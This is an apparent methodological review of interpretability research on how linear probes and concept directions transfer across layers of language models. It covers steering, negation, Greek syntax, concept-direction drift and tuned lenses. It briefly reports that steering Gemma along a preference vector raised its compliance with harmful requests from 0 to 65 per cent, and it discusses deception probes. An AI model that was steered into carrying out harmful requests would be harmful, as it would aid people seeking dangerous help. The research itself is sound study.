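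They describe the preference vector as a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. The matrix supports this for layers 26 to 59, a little over half the depth.

### Steering along the preference vector

To test whether the direction affects the model's choices, the researchers added the probe's weight vector to the residual stream over the tokens of one task and subtracted it over the tokens of the other. They did this at layer 23, scaling the vector to 6 per cent of the average activation's length. The model then chose the task with the added vector about 99 per cent of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1 per cent of the time. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

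The same vector raised the share from about 5 to about 95 per cent under the six other personas. It also affected more than the choice between two tasks. Adding it at every token raised the share of harmful requests that the model carried out from 0 to 65 per cent.

The researchers repeated the steering test at 20 depths, each time with the probe trained at that depth. The effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26, peaked at layer 23, and collapsed above layer 35. Layers 17 to 26 lie almost exactly in the gap between the early and late families, where the code at the closing token was still settling. Steering had almost no effect in most of the block where the code was stable. Because the researchers never steered one layer with another layer's probe, the results don't show whether a direction from layer 50 would steer at layer 23.

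An experiment on the closing token suggests a reason. The researchers presented the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at that token from one run into the other. If the token carries the choice, the model should follow the run the activations came from. Copying at a single layer changed the choice in more than half of the cases between layers 28 and 34, but almost never up to layer 24 or from layer 35 on. By layer 35, the rest of the network has apparently received the information it needs from the token.

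Preferences remain readable at the closing token long after layer 35. The stable code in the last third of the network may therefore be left over from earlier layers, since information in a residual stream persists unless a layer overwrites it. The two experiments aren't perfectly matched, because the copied activations came from prompts with two tasks and the transfer matrix came from prompts with one.

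When the researchers projected the direction out of the stream at every token, the model still made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs, even at layer 23. Removing random directions changed more choices, with agreement between 75 and 96 per cent. The researchers suggest that the choice is spread over many other directions, so the model can do without this one. They also consider whether removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change, but this wouldn't explain why random directions had a larger effect. That may be because a random direction overlaps with the few coordinates that have very large activations, whereas a probe learns to avoid them during training.

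A probe can also read a variable well but have little effect on behaviour when used for steering. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model, the best probe had a correlation of 0.946 with the utilities, but steering with it in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks shifted choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The researchers point out that Qwen sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parts, which may make the model harder to steer with a single direction.

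### Greek word order

Zacharopoulos and colleagues used Greek sentences such as "The teacher that the student likes is leaving". Greek marks subjects and objects with case endings, so the subject of the relative clause can come before its verb (the usual order) or after it without changing the meaning. They trained probes to distinguish the two orders. The main experiment used 128 sentences and Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek-English model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

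For each sentence and layer, the researchers took the activations of the tokens after the word "that" and reduced them to four numbers: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). The probe was a logistic regression on these numbers. They chose this summary because it is compact and makes the signs of the weights easy to follow from layer to layer.

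Probes trained and tested at the same layer could read the word order from early layers onwards. Their performance was best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. Probes trained at one layer between about 5 and 19 also worked at the other layers in that range. The researchers then trained a single probe on layers 20 to 31 together and tested it at each layer from 0 to 19. Its AUC was significantly below 0.5 over a run of early layers.

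Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that the late layers recode word order in a particular direction, towards the usual form. They argue against three other explanations:

- If the late layers had merely lost the information, transfer should be near chance, with no strong bias towards one class.
- Compression of the features could produce a bias, but it would be unlikely to flip the signs of all four weights together, as happened around layer 22.
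- A probe that simply didn't fit the early layers should make noisy errors, but this one gave nearly every sentence the same label.

The bias towards one label is weak support for these arguments, because the late probe gave that label to 99.3 per cent of the unusual sentences and 98.0 per cent of the usual ones, and an offset shift can cause this even in a probe with random weights. Activations typically grow with depth, so the variance at an early layer may lie far outside the range on which the late probe was trained. In that case, all the early sentences fall on the same side of the threshold unless one rescales the features at each layer. Information loss combined with such a shift would produce the same nearly uniform labels.

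The probe labelled 2.0 per cent of the usual sentences "unusual" but only 0.7 per cent of the unusual ones, which points towards a reversal. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread in both classes, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.39. But with 64 sentences in each class, the difference amounts to less than one sentence per layer.

### How surprising is an AUC below 0.5?

The AUC is better evidence that the late probe ranks early sentences backwards. How informative this is about the network depends on how often an arbitrary probe would also rank them backwards.

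With only four features, this could happen often. If the noise is equal in all four and the late probe has learned nothing, so that its weights point in a random direction, its cosine with the best early probe will be below −0.5 about one time in five. At a layer whose own probe has a separation of 2, that gives an AUC of 0.24 or lower. Layers 5 to 19 share a code, so a direction that is backwards at one of them will be backwards at the others, and a long run of such layers adds little evidence. This is a real possibility, since the late probe's training data came partly from layers where word order was hardly readable.

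Probing the full activation vectors would not remove the problem, because activations vary mostly along relatively few directions. For example, *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) measured transfer between datasets by training a probe on one kind of conflict between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge and testing it on another kind at each layer. The AUC was 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11, both significantly below chance, but random directions produced values just as extreme. A fixed direction's AUC on a given dataset and layer need not be close to 0.5.

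The significance test in the Greek study compares the AUC with 0.5, so it doesn't address this. A better baseline would test random directions, or late probes trained on shuffled labels, on the same early layers. Zacharopoulos and colleagues did find the same pattern with 1,024 sentences and in two other versions of the model, so chance differences between sentences are unlikely to be the cause. However, versions of one model are not independent evidence about language models in general.

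The change of sign in the weights is harder to dismiss, and the four statistics may well have reversed, but they can reverse without the direction of the code reversing. Suppose that at an early layer, sentences in the unusual order have an extra component of length 2 along some direction. This adds 4 to the squared length of their activations, so their variance is higher. A later layer leaves this component unchanged but gives sentences in the usual order a component of length 3 along a different direction, which adds 9. The usual sentences now have the higher variance, so a probe on variance ranks the classes backwards. A probe that reads the first direction still works, because the network has added a second code without changing the first.

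Zacharopoulos and colleagues published the saved activations, so other researchers can repeat the test on the same vectors. The team names several limits. Linear probes may miss information in the late layers, and the template sentences may contain regularities that help the probe. The study covers only one construction in one language. The usual order always puts the subject first, so the late layers might be moving towards a common form rather than a syntactic one. The team says that establishing the recoding would require intervening on the late layers.

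### What early probes read

Transfer between early and late layers can also fail because the probes read two different variables, as in the Othello example of who placed a disc and who owns it now. Negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" can reveal this problem in truth probes. The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on plain statements ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10. Each probe was tested at the layer where it was trained, so the result concerns transfer from plain to negated statements, not between layers. But because the researchers repeated the test at every layer, it also shows how the variable that a probe reads changes with depth.

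Following earlier work, Poulis and colleagues describe the activations with two directions. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for a plain statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Activations vary with $y$ along the first direction and with the product $y \cdot p$ along the second. They associate the second direction with polarity, meaning whether the statement contains a "not".

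In these statements, both plain and negated, the product is $+1$ exactly when the named city lies in the named country. "Paris is not in Australia" is true and negated, so the product is $-1$. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so the product is $+1$. Early probes therefore seem to detect whether the city and the country belong together, and the "not" does not affect their output yet.

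At layer 7, the direction for the product explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, and the direction for truth itself about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 truth was ahead. A short calculation connects these figures to the scores. Suppose the two directions are orthogonal, with equal noise, and the product has strength $a$ and truth has strength $b$. On plain statements the two variables are identical, so the best probe has weights $(a, b)$ and uses both. On negated statements they have opposite signs, and the share of its separation that the probe keeps is

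$$\frac{b^2 - a^2}{b^2 + a^2}$$

If we take the fractions of variance as rough values for $a^2$ and $b^2$, the share at layer 7 is −0.58. A probe with a separation of 6 on plain statements would then have an AUC below 0.01 on negated ones. At layer 12 the share is zero and the AUC is 0.5, and at later layers the ranking is correct. These estimates agree with the measured results, which show complete inversion up to layer 10 and recovery in the middle layers.

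These results don't show how the layer-7 probe would perform at layer 20, because Poulis and colleagues compared the probes' directions across layers but not their scores at other layers. If the match between city and country keeps its direction, the early probe would still work at layer 20 on plain statements and would still rank negated ones backwards. A transfer matrix from plain statements alone would then suggest a stable code for truth, even though the early probe was detecting the match. The product's declining share of the variance doesn't rule this out, because the share also falls when the truth signal grows and the product stays the same.

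Probe transfer also depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, probes trained with this added text were almost orthogonal to those trained without it, and at some layers the original probes scored much lower on activations from the new prompt. A transfer matrix measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

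In the preference study, too, the early probes may read a different variable from the late ones. The model tends to rank harmful requests low, so a probe that detects only a task's topic could predict utilities fairly well. The researchers removed the layer-32 direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes predicted the utilities of unseen tasks almost as well as before, but did much worse on topics missing from their training data. The layer-2 probe, with its correlation of 0.6, could be reading a similar topic signal.

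The researchers tested the late code in a way comparable to negation. The layer-32 probe normally scored harmless conversations higher than harmful ones. When the model played the evil character, this order reversed, but it didn't reverse for a probe trained on a separate text encoder. The reversal was clear only in Gemma and only at the end of a prefilled answer. Running the early probes on the same conversations would help show whether they detect the model's evaluation of a task or just the task's topic.

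*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) uses cross-layer transfer to look for probes that read superficial features. Some probes for the components of an emotion were very accurate in the first layers but did poorly when applied to later ones. The paper suggests that these early probes picked up something like sentence length. This may be right, but transfer would also fail if the model encoded the component differently in later layers. And a probe that reads a superficial feature could transfer well if the model keeps that feature. Testing the early probes on sentences of equal length would check the paper's explanation more directly.

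Scores within each layer may not show where such a confound ends. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes for deception reached an AUC above 0.98 within the first 15 to 20 per cent of the layers of four Gemma 3 models. The researchers worried that these probes were detecting the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation, so they excluded the first 30 per cent of layers when choosing the best layer. The AUC stayed above 0.996 beyond that point, but probes that detected the prompt at every depth could produce the same plateau.

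Two other studies found that probes transfer better between datasets at later layers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe for the direction of cause and effect, trained on questions with real-world words, was near chance on questions with nonsense words up to layer 16. At layer 24, its accuracy was 0.84 on one type of question and 0.91 on another. The researchers infer that early probes respond to the particular words and later ones to the abstract relation. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.500 on spontaneous lies at layers 20 and 25, and 0.873 at layer 35.

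Both studies report accuracy, so a misplaced decision threshold could explain part of the improvement. Nonsense words may well shift early activations away from those for real words. The deception researchers note that a probe can put nearly all items in one class. If it puts all of them in one class, its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.500. The AUC at the same layers would show whether the early probes already ranked the items correctly.

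### Where the blocks begin and end

The layers that share a code differ considerably between studies:

| Variable | Model | Basis of the comparison | Layers that belong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between tasks (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*) | Gemma-3-27B, 62 layers | Transfer scores | About 26 to 59 |
| Greek word order (Zacharopoulos and colleagues) | Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, 32 layers | Transfer scores of probes on four statistics | About 5 to 19 |
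| Truth of simple factual statements (Poulis and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 32 layers | Cosines between probes | Middle layers onwards |

The block for preferences begins about 40 per cent of the way through the network and continues to the last layer tested. The block for word order begins much earlier and ends at about 60 per cent, roughly where the layers' own probes begin to fail, so the variable may simply have faded. Variables can also differ within a single model. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for arithmetic and for counting cities began to work at later layers than probes for simple facts, and that their directions converged less clearly with depth. Not every variable has blocks. Kirch and colleagues found that the transfer of jailbreak probes declined smoothly with the distance between layers.

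Comparing whole activations would miss these differences. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between activations at different layers of one language model and found three blocks (layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 35, and layer 36). Yet features learned from layers 10 and 15 of the same model were active mainly near those layers, well inside the middle block. If the activations for all inputs share a large component, their cosine similarity can stay high across layers while the code for a particular variable changes.

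*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) suggests more continuity between layers. The study trained small adapters that let a model describe its own internal features in words. One adapter, trained on features from all 32 layers without being told which layer each feature came from, did as well as 32 separate adapters, and slightly better on one measure. The paper takes this as evidence that the relation between directions and meanings is well preserved across the residual stream. It also offers a less interesting explanation, that the adapter mostly adds a constant vector that prompts the model to give useful descriptions. Under either explanation, this is a weaker test than applying a readout to a layer it wasn't trained on, because the adapter was trained on all the layers together.

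*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that in transformers that classify rows of tables, probes generally worked better at layers after the one they were trained on than at layers before it. The paper concludes that each layer adds new features and keeps the old ones. A signal that becomes easier to read with depth could produce the same asymmetry. Gemma's early-layer preference probes don't fit the idea that layers add features and keep the old ones, because they largely failed at the late layers, where the utilities were easiest to read.

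## How far concept directions turn from layer to layer

Henry measured how far the directions of 17 concepts turn with depth in 29 language models, comparing each concept's direction at one layer with its direction at another. These measurements don't establish whether a probe trained at one layer would still work at another, which few studies have tested.

The models are base models, without chat training, from families such as GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Llama and Qwen2.5. They have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The concepts include negation, sentiment, certainty, formality and urgency. Nearly every concept has 250 pairs of passages, written by language models and mostly 150 to 350 tokens long. Both passages in a pair have the same topic, but only one is meant to express the concept. Henry read the residual stream at the last token of each passage.

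### The measure

The concept's direction at layer $\ell$ is the mean difference $\delta_\ell$ between the two classes, scaled to length 1, and the measure of agreement between two layers is the absolute cosine:

$$u_\ell = \frac{\delta_\ell}{\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert}, \qquad |u_i \cdot u_j|$$

Unlike a trained probe's weights, the mean difference doesn't change direction when only the noise changes, so it tracks the direction along which the network writes the variable.

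The mean difference is usually a good probe, but sometimes a poor one. On six of the models, its AUC on new passages averaged 0.965, compared with 0.998 for logistic regression. Most of the gap came from a minority of cases. Logistic regression added only 0.002 where the mean difference reached 0.99, but 0.119 where it fell below 0.95.

Taking the absolute value of the cosine between two layers' directions hides reversals, so a complete reversal would count as no turn. Henry justifies this by saying that the sign only reflects which class has the positive label. But the labels are the same at every layer, so a negative cosine would mean that the earlier layer's direction ranks the classes backwards at the later layer.

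### Where a concept takes shape

Henry measures the turn across stretches of layers called Concept Allocation Zones. To find them, one computes the concept's separation at each layer:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^+_\ell + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma^-_\ell\right)}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the class averages. The denominator is the typical scatter within a class, summed over all coordinates. Plotted against depth, $S$ has one or more peaks. Each peak that stands out enough gets a zone, and the boundary between two zones is the lowest point between their peaks. Together the zones cover the whole network, from the first layer to the last.

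The separation $S$ includes variance in all directions, whereas a probe's $d'$ includes only the noise along the probe's direction. If a layer writes unrelated material in other directions and the total variance rises fourfold, $S$ falls by half, even though a probe on the old direction separates the concept as well as before. A dip in $S$ between two peaks may therefore come from other content in the stream rather than from a change to the concept.

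Across the 493 combinations of model and concept, the cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of a zone averaged 0.285. It was below 0.5 in 91.5 per cent of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4 per cent. Directions turned substantially on average in every model, with mean cosines ranging from 0.103 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B. On average, the start and end directions were still more similar than two random directions, which would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02 in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

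The average of 0.285 depends on where the zones begin and end. Directions tended to turn more in wider zones, with a correlation of −0.53 between a zone's width and its cosine. Different detection settings would therefore change the average even if the models stayed the same. In the 113 combinations with only one zone, the cosine compares the first layer of the network with the last.

The turn from one layer to the next depends less on the zones. Inside a zone, the cosine between neighbouring layers averaged 0.705, a turn of about 45°. Henry expects directions to turn more per layer in shallow models because these have fewer layers to do the same work. This fits GPT-2, which has 12 layers and a cosine of 0.41 per step, and Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers and a cosine of 0.81. But OPT-125m also has a cosine of 0.81, with only 12 layers.

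### Could noise explain the turn?

A direction estimated from a few hundred passages has some error, so two estimates of the same direction won't have a cosine of exactly 1. Henry split each concept's pairs in half, estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, and compared the two. In seven models from six families, the average cosine was between 0.966 and 0.975, with a mean of 0.970.

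These estimates come from the layer where $S$ peaks, which is where the direction is easiest to estimate. At the start of a zone the estimates are noisier, and Henry acknowledges that the proper baseline for the start-to-end comparison is probably lower than 0.970. We can work out roughly how much noisier they would have to be. With $n$ pairs in each sample, two independent estimates of one direction have an expected cosine of about

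$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n}$$

where $c$ measures the noise relative to the squared length of the mean difference. A cosine of 0.970 with 125 pairs in each half gives a $c$ of about 3.9. For noise alone to lower the start-to-end cosine to 0.285, $c$ would have to be about 700 times as large at the start of the zone as at the peak. Since $c$ grows with the inverse square of the separation, the concept would have to be about 27 times less separated there.

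A dip that deep is unlikely between two peaks. It is more plausible at the network's first layer, because the last token of a passage, presumably a full stop in most cases, has had only one layer to collect information from the other tokens. Every combination has a zone that starts at that layer. Splitting the pairs at the starting layers would settle the question, and the saved data are enough to do this.

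Noise did matter for Gemma-2-2b, whose two half-sample estimates had a cosine of only 0.760. Trained probes reached AUCs between 0.89 and 0.999, so the concepts were present in the activations, but the pairs differed from one another along many more directions than in other models. Henry estimates that this model needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction and treats the results for the Gemma-2 family as uninformative.

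### What a low cosine leaves open

A cosine of 0.285 is consistent with a rotated code or a re-encoded one. An added code can also produce it, as in the earlier example with two coordinates. If the old copy stays in place, adding another copy at right angles to it and 3.4 times as strong gives the same cosine.

Scaling the directions to unit length discards their original lengths, which would help narrow the choice. Multiplying the signed cosine by $\lVert\delta_{\text{end}}\rVert / \lVert\delta_{\text{start}}\rVert$ gives the share of the original mean difference that remains along the original direction. If the result is far below 1, the old copy has shrunk or disappeared, which rules out a purely added code. A result near 1 fits both a second copy and a code that has turned and grown stronger. Only the correlations between individual scores described earlier can distinguish these two cases.

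It is also unclear how long a direction lasts after its zone. In version 1 of the preprint, from May 2026, Henry wrote that it stays stable through the remaining layers. Version 2, from August, withdraws that claim because the measurements only cover the next layer. Of the 1,091 zones, 493 end at the network's last layer and so have no next layer to compare. For these, the original calculation compared the last layer with itself and counted the result as a cosine of 1.

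For the other 598 zones, the cosine across the next step averaged 0.828, and about half of the values were above 0.85. A cosine of 0.828 is a turn of 34°, compared with about 45° for a step inside a zone. If each further layer turned the direction by another 34°, always towards a new direction, the cosine would fall back to about 0.285 after six or seven layers.

### Removing the direction

Henry also tested what happens when one removes a concept's direction while the model is running. This replaces each activation $h$ with

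$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

so that nothing is left along $u$. The removal takes place at the first layer after a zone, using the direction from the zone's end, or at the last layer if the zone ends there. The outcome is the drop in separation at the last layer. On average, removing the concept's direction lowered separation by 66.3 per cent, and removing a random direction lowered it by 0.07 per cent. In all 472 combinations tested, the concept's direction did better than each of ten random ones.

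The 472 exclude cases where removing the concept's direction did not lower separation. Nearly all of the excluded cases appear to come from the two smaller GPT-2 models, where the removal often raised separation.

Random directions are a weak baseline. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average $1/d$ of the squared length of any given vector, so removing that direction has almost no effect. Directions for other concepts, or random combinations of directions in which the activations vary a lot, would be a stronger baseline.

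Part of the 66.3 per cent also follows from how the measure works. Removing $u_\ell$ at the layer where it was estimated makes the class averages coincide, so the separation there is exactly zero. Any separation at the last layer must then come from later layers that restored the difference, and fewer layers can do this when the removal is closer to the last layer.

The information can remain even when separation falls. After the same kind of removal, the AUC for reading the concept on new passages stayed at about 0.95 in Gemma-2-2b, but fell from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2. Henry didn't test whether the removal changed what any model wrote.

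### A control that reversed its result

The advice in version 1 was to take a probe from the end of a zone, once the direction has settled, rather than from the peak of the separation curve. In 341 of the 493 combinations (69.2 per cent), removing directions just after the zones lowers the final separation more than removing them at the peaks. But the layers after the zones are also deeper than the peaks, so depth alone might explain the advantage.

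Version 1 reported a control for depth in which the settled directions kept a lead of 32.5 percentage points, but the comparison was unfair in two ways. The experiment removed settled directions at several layers at once, 2.57 on average, but removed control directions at only one. The control layer was also about 36 per cent of the way through the network, while the deepest layers used for the settled directions were at about 96 per cent.

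In version 2, each layer after a zone has its own control layer at a similar depth. The layers after the zones outperform their controls in only 263 of 493 combinations (53.3 per cent), which is no better than chance ($p = 0.456$). In 453 combinations, at least one control layer lay inside a zone, because no layer follows the last zone. So even layers where the direction was supposedly still turning did about as well. The earlier advantage of the layers after the zones therefore comes from their greater depth, not from the direction having settled there.

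Even the benefit of later layers may appear only in removal experiments, which favour layers close to the point of measurement. When Henry used the mean differences as ordinary probes on six models, the average AUC difference between probes from the peak and from just after the zone was less than 0.006, which could be due to chance.

Several other claims from version 1 are gone:

- A supposed difference between two common types of attention disappeared when the sample grew from 23 to 29 models and some of the original models gave different results on a second run.
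- A supposed size threshold at 400 to 500 million parameters doesn't hold, because three of the seven models below 500 million do as well as the large ones.
- Version 1 described a detector that finds the point where turning stops. The code never contained one, and the end of a zone comes only from the separation curve.
- Version 1 claimed that a concept's turning was unrelated to the depth at which it settles. In version 2, concepts that turn more settle deeper, with a rank correlation of −0.75 between cosine and depth across the 17 concepts. Some of this comes from the width of the zones, and with all 29 models the remaining relation could be chance.

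The main numbers also changed from version 1, where the average start-to-end cosine was 0.233 and the next-step cosine was 0.942. The corrected results still show that directions turn a long way, but exactly how far depends on the zones.

### Other measurements over depth

Two studies discussed earlier report cosines to compare with these. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compares steering directions at different layers, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* compares trained probes.

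In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey and Singh (2026) tracked whole activations rather than the direction of one variable. They averaged the activations over the tokens of 150 short prompts in three small models and computed the cosine between neighbouring layers. In GPT-2, the cosine was between 0.35 and 0.55 in the first quarter of the network, between 0.70 and 0.85 in the middle half, and between 0.60 and 0.70 in the last quarter.

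| What is compared | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean differences, inside a zone (Henry) | 1 layer | About 0.71 |
| Mean differences, out of a zone (Henry) | 1 layer | 0.83 |
| Mean differences, start and end of a zone (Henry) | Whole zone | 0.29 |
| Steering directions for risk-taking | 2 layers | Mostly about 0.5 |
| Preference probes in the later layers of Gemma-3-27B | 3 layers | At least 0.8 |
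| Whole activations in the middle of GPT-2 (Pandey and Singh) | 1 layer | 0.70 to 0.85 |

The steering directions turn about as fast as the concept directions do inside their zones. If a direction turned twice, each time with a cosine of 0.71 and towards an unrelated new direction, the cosine between the first and last directions would be about 0.5. The preference directions turn much more slowly, even though trained probes contain more arbitrary weights than mean differences do. But the preference directions come from layers where the code had already settled, so they aren't evidence against fast turning in earlier layers.

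As with *The Birth of Knowledge*, whole activations are not a reliable substitute for a variable's direction. In GPT-2, Henry's concept directions had a cosine of only 0.41 from one layer to the next inside their zones, well below the cosines for whole activations in the middle layers.

Pandey and Singh also measured the angle between what one layer adds to the stream and what the next layer adds. It averaged 41° to 48° for prompts that need several steps of reasoning and 15° to 18° for small variations in wording. They suggest that the angle reflects how complex the computation is. However, the prompts also differ in content and form, and one plot's caption describes its values as mock data. The numbers need to be checked by rerunning the published code.

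### Does the cosine predict transfer?

For a probe that points along the mean difference, the transfer formula becomes

$$d'_{i\to j} = \frac{\lVert\delta_j\rVert \, (u_i\cdot u_j)}{\sigma_j(u_i)}$$

where $\sigma_j(u_i)$ is the noise at layer $j$ along the old direction. The signed cosine is one factor in this formula. The others are the size of the new mean difference and the noise along the old direction, which the cosine leaves out.

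Mean differences have an average AUC of 0.965 on their own layers, which corresponds to a separation of about 2.6 standard deviations between the class means. If the noise is the same along the old and new directions, a cosine of 0.285 gives the old probe an AUC of 0.70, or 0.30 if the sign is negative. If the noise along the old direction is a third as large, the old probe reaches 0.94 with a positive cosine. The published cosines are consistent with all three outcomes.

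Nabi compared a model before and after reinforcement learning but never tested the earlier probe on the later model, which leaves the same question open. The mean differences from the two stages had an average cosine of 0.453, about as low as that of the trained probes. The earlier probe could still do well despite the low cosine, since each stage's own probe separated the classes perfectly.

In their study of truth directions, Ying and colleagues tested how well cosines predict transfer, using logistic-regression probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. For each pair of datasets, such as definitions and sycophantic lies, they trained a probe on one and tested it on the other. Across these pairs, the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights directions by how much the activations vary along them, explained 98 per cent of the variance in AUC, compared with 56 per cent for the plain cosine.

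They also simulated Gaussian data and data with heavy or lopsided tails, in 500 to 1,000 dimensions, with only a few dimensions carrying most of the variance. In these simulations, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 95.7 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in AUC, while the plain cosine explained 1.2 to 55.3 per cent.

Much of the Mahalanobis cosine's success follows from the algebra of the transfer formula. The experiment adds evidence that the formula's assumptions hold well enough in real activations, and the simulations suggest that heavy tails don't make the formula much less accurate.

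All of these comparisons are between kinds of truth at one layer. A single line relating cosine to AUC would probably fit less well between layers, because a variable can be much easier to read at some layers than at others. In the truth study, it was easy to read everywhere, with every dataset's own probe having an AUC above 0.95. With the version of the Mahalanobis cosine that Ying and colleagues use, a cosine of 0.63 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 at a layer whose own separation is 2, and to 0.86 at a layer where it is 6.

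The plain cosine's poor record at predicting transfer may not carry over to Henry's measurements either. Ying and colleagues compared trained weights, which have arbitrary components in low-variance directions. Henry's mean differences have no such components, because two class averages can't be far apart along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. Cosines between mean differences might predict transfer better than cosines between trained probes, or noise might spoil the relation in another way.

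The same analysis across layers would settle this. For every pair of layers, one would compute the signed cosine between mean differences, the plain and Mahalanobis cosines between trained probes, and the AUC of each probe at the other layer. If probes from earlier layers still worked well across a typical zone, much of the turn that Henry found would make little difference to a fixed readout. If they failed while the variable remained readable, the low cosines would reflect a change that later computation would have to accommodate. Henry has published the activations for all 29 models and 17 concepts, so the analysis would not require running the models again.

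## Learned maps and shared feature dictionaries between layers

When a probe fails at another layer but that layer's own probe works, the network may have rotated the variable's code or re-encoded it. To find out which, an experimenter can fit a general map between the two layers' activations and use it to translate the probe from one layer to the other. If the translated probe works, a change of coordinates may explain the original failure. An experimenter can also study the problem without a probe, by using sparse dictionaries to break activations into features and following those features through the layers.

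### Carrying a probe through a map

Suppose that a probe $w_i$ from layer $i$ fails at layer $j$. The experimenter runs the network on ordinary text, saves the activations at both layers, and fits a matrix $M$ and a vector $b$ so that $M h_j + b$ comes as close as possible to $h_i$. Applying the old probe to the translated activations gives

$$w_i \cdot (M h_j + b) = (M^\top w_i)\cdot h_j + w_i \cdot b$$

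The map therefore turns the old probe into a new one for layer $j$, with weights $M^\top w_i$. The new probe's score should be compared with the scores of the untranslated probe and layer $j$'s own probe.

The map must be fitted without the variable's labels, because a map trained on them can compute the variable itself. For example, $M = w_i w_j^\top / \lVert w_i\rVert^2$ turns the layer $i$ probe $w_i$ into exactly $w_j$, the probe trained at layer $j$. The transferred probe would then succeed whenever layer $j$'s own probe did, regardless of what layer $i$ contained.

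Fitting the map without labels doesn't entirely remove this danger. If $M$ is a least-squares fit, $M^\top w_i$ is the linear readout of layer $j$ that best predicts the old probe's scores. When the old probe is nearly perfect and the experimenter fits the map on the same kind of statements the probe classifies, those scores are almost as good as labels.

The earlier example of negated statements shows how much a map depends on the text it is fitted on. Suppose an early layer encodes only whether a statement's city and country belong together, and a later layer has replaced this with whether the statement is true. The two variables are identical on plain statements, so a map fitted on plain statements restores the early probe completely. They are uncorrelated across equal numbers of plain and negated statements, so a map fitted on that mixture leaves the probe at chance.

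With 90 per cent plain statements, the correlation is 0.8 and the carried probe again ranks plain statements perfectly. A better warning sign is that the map explains only 64 per cent of the variance in the old probe's scores on the mixed text.

The experimenter also has to decide how flexible the map can be. An affine map can stretch, squash and mix directions as well as rotate them. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier researchers used an affine map to join the lower half of one network to the upper half of another, separately trained network, with little loss in performance. An affine map's success between two layers is therefore weak evidence that they hold a variable in nearly the same form. A map that can only rotate and reflect is a stricter test, but it still needs a random baseline, because the cosine between rotated random directions was 0.68 in the two-game Othello study.

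### The model's own readout as a probe

At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the normalised activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to activations from earlier layers. It amounts to a backward transfer test with the model's own output stage as the probe.

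The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured some tokens over others, and its average predictions differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

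They therefore gave each layer a translator, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that bring its activations into the format of the last layer. The result is the tuned lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

The vector corrects for later layers whose outputs aren't zero on average, and the matrix corrects for directions that change with depth. Training minimises the divergence between the model's final prediction and the prediction from layer $\ell$:

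$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_\ell)\big]$$

Here $p_{\text{final}}$ and $p_\ell$ are probability distributions over the next token, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero only when they agree. The model stays frozen while each translator, which starts as the identity, trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or 66 million tokens in all. The target is the model's own output, so training needs no human labels. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens across the models tested and had a much smaller bias.

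Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On assistant conversations, they did about as well as translators trained on Vicuna. The general format of the activations can therefore persist through further training, although Nabi found a low cosine similarity between one direction before reinforcement learning and the same direction afterward.

### Transfer penalties in Pythia 12B

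Belrose and colleagues then applied every layer's translator to every other layer of Pythia 12B, which gave an early transfer matrix for a language model, and perhaps the first. Each cell holds a transfer penalty. If $L_i(j)$ is the prediction loss of the translator from layer $i$ when it reads layer $j$, the penalty is

$$P(i \to j) = L_i(j) - L_i(i)$$

The diagonal is zero by definition. Penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers, as one would expect if the format drifts gradually.

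The matrix was not symmetric. Layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with very large variance. Penalties were higher from layers with these dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

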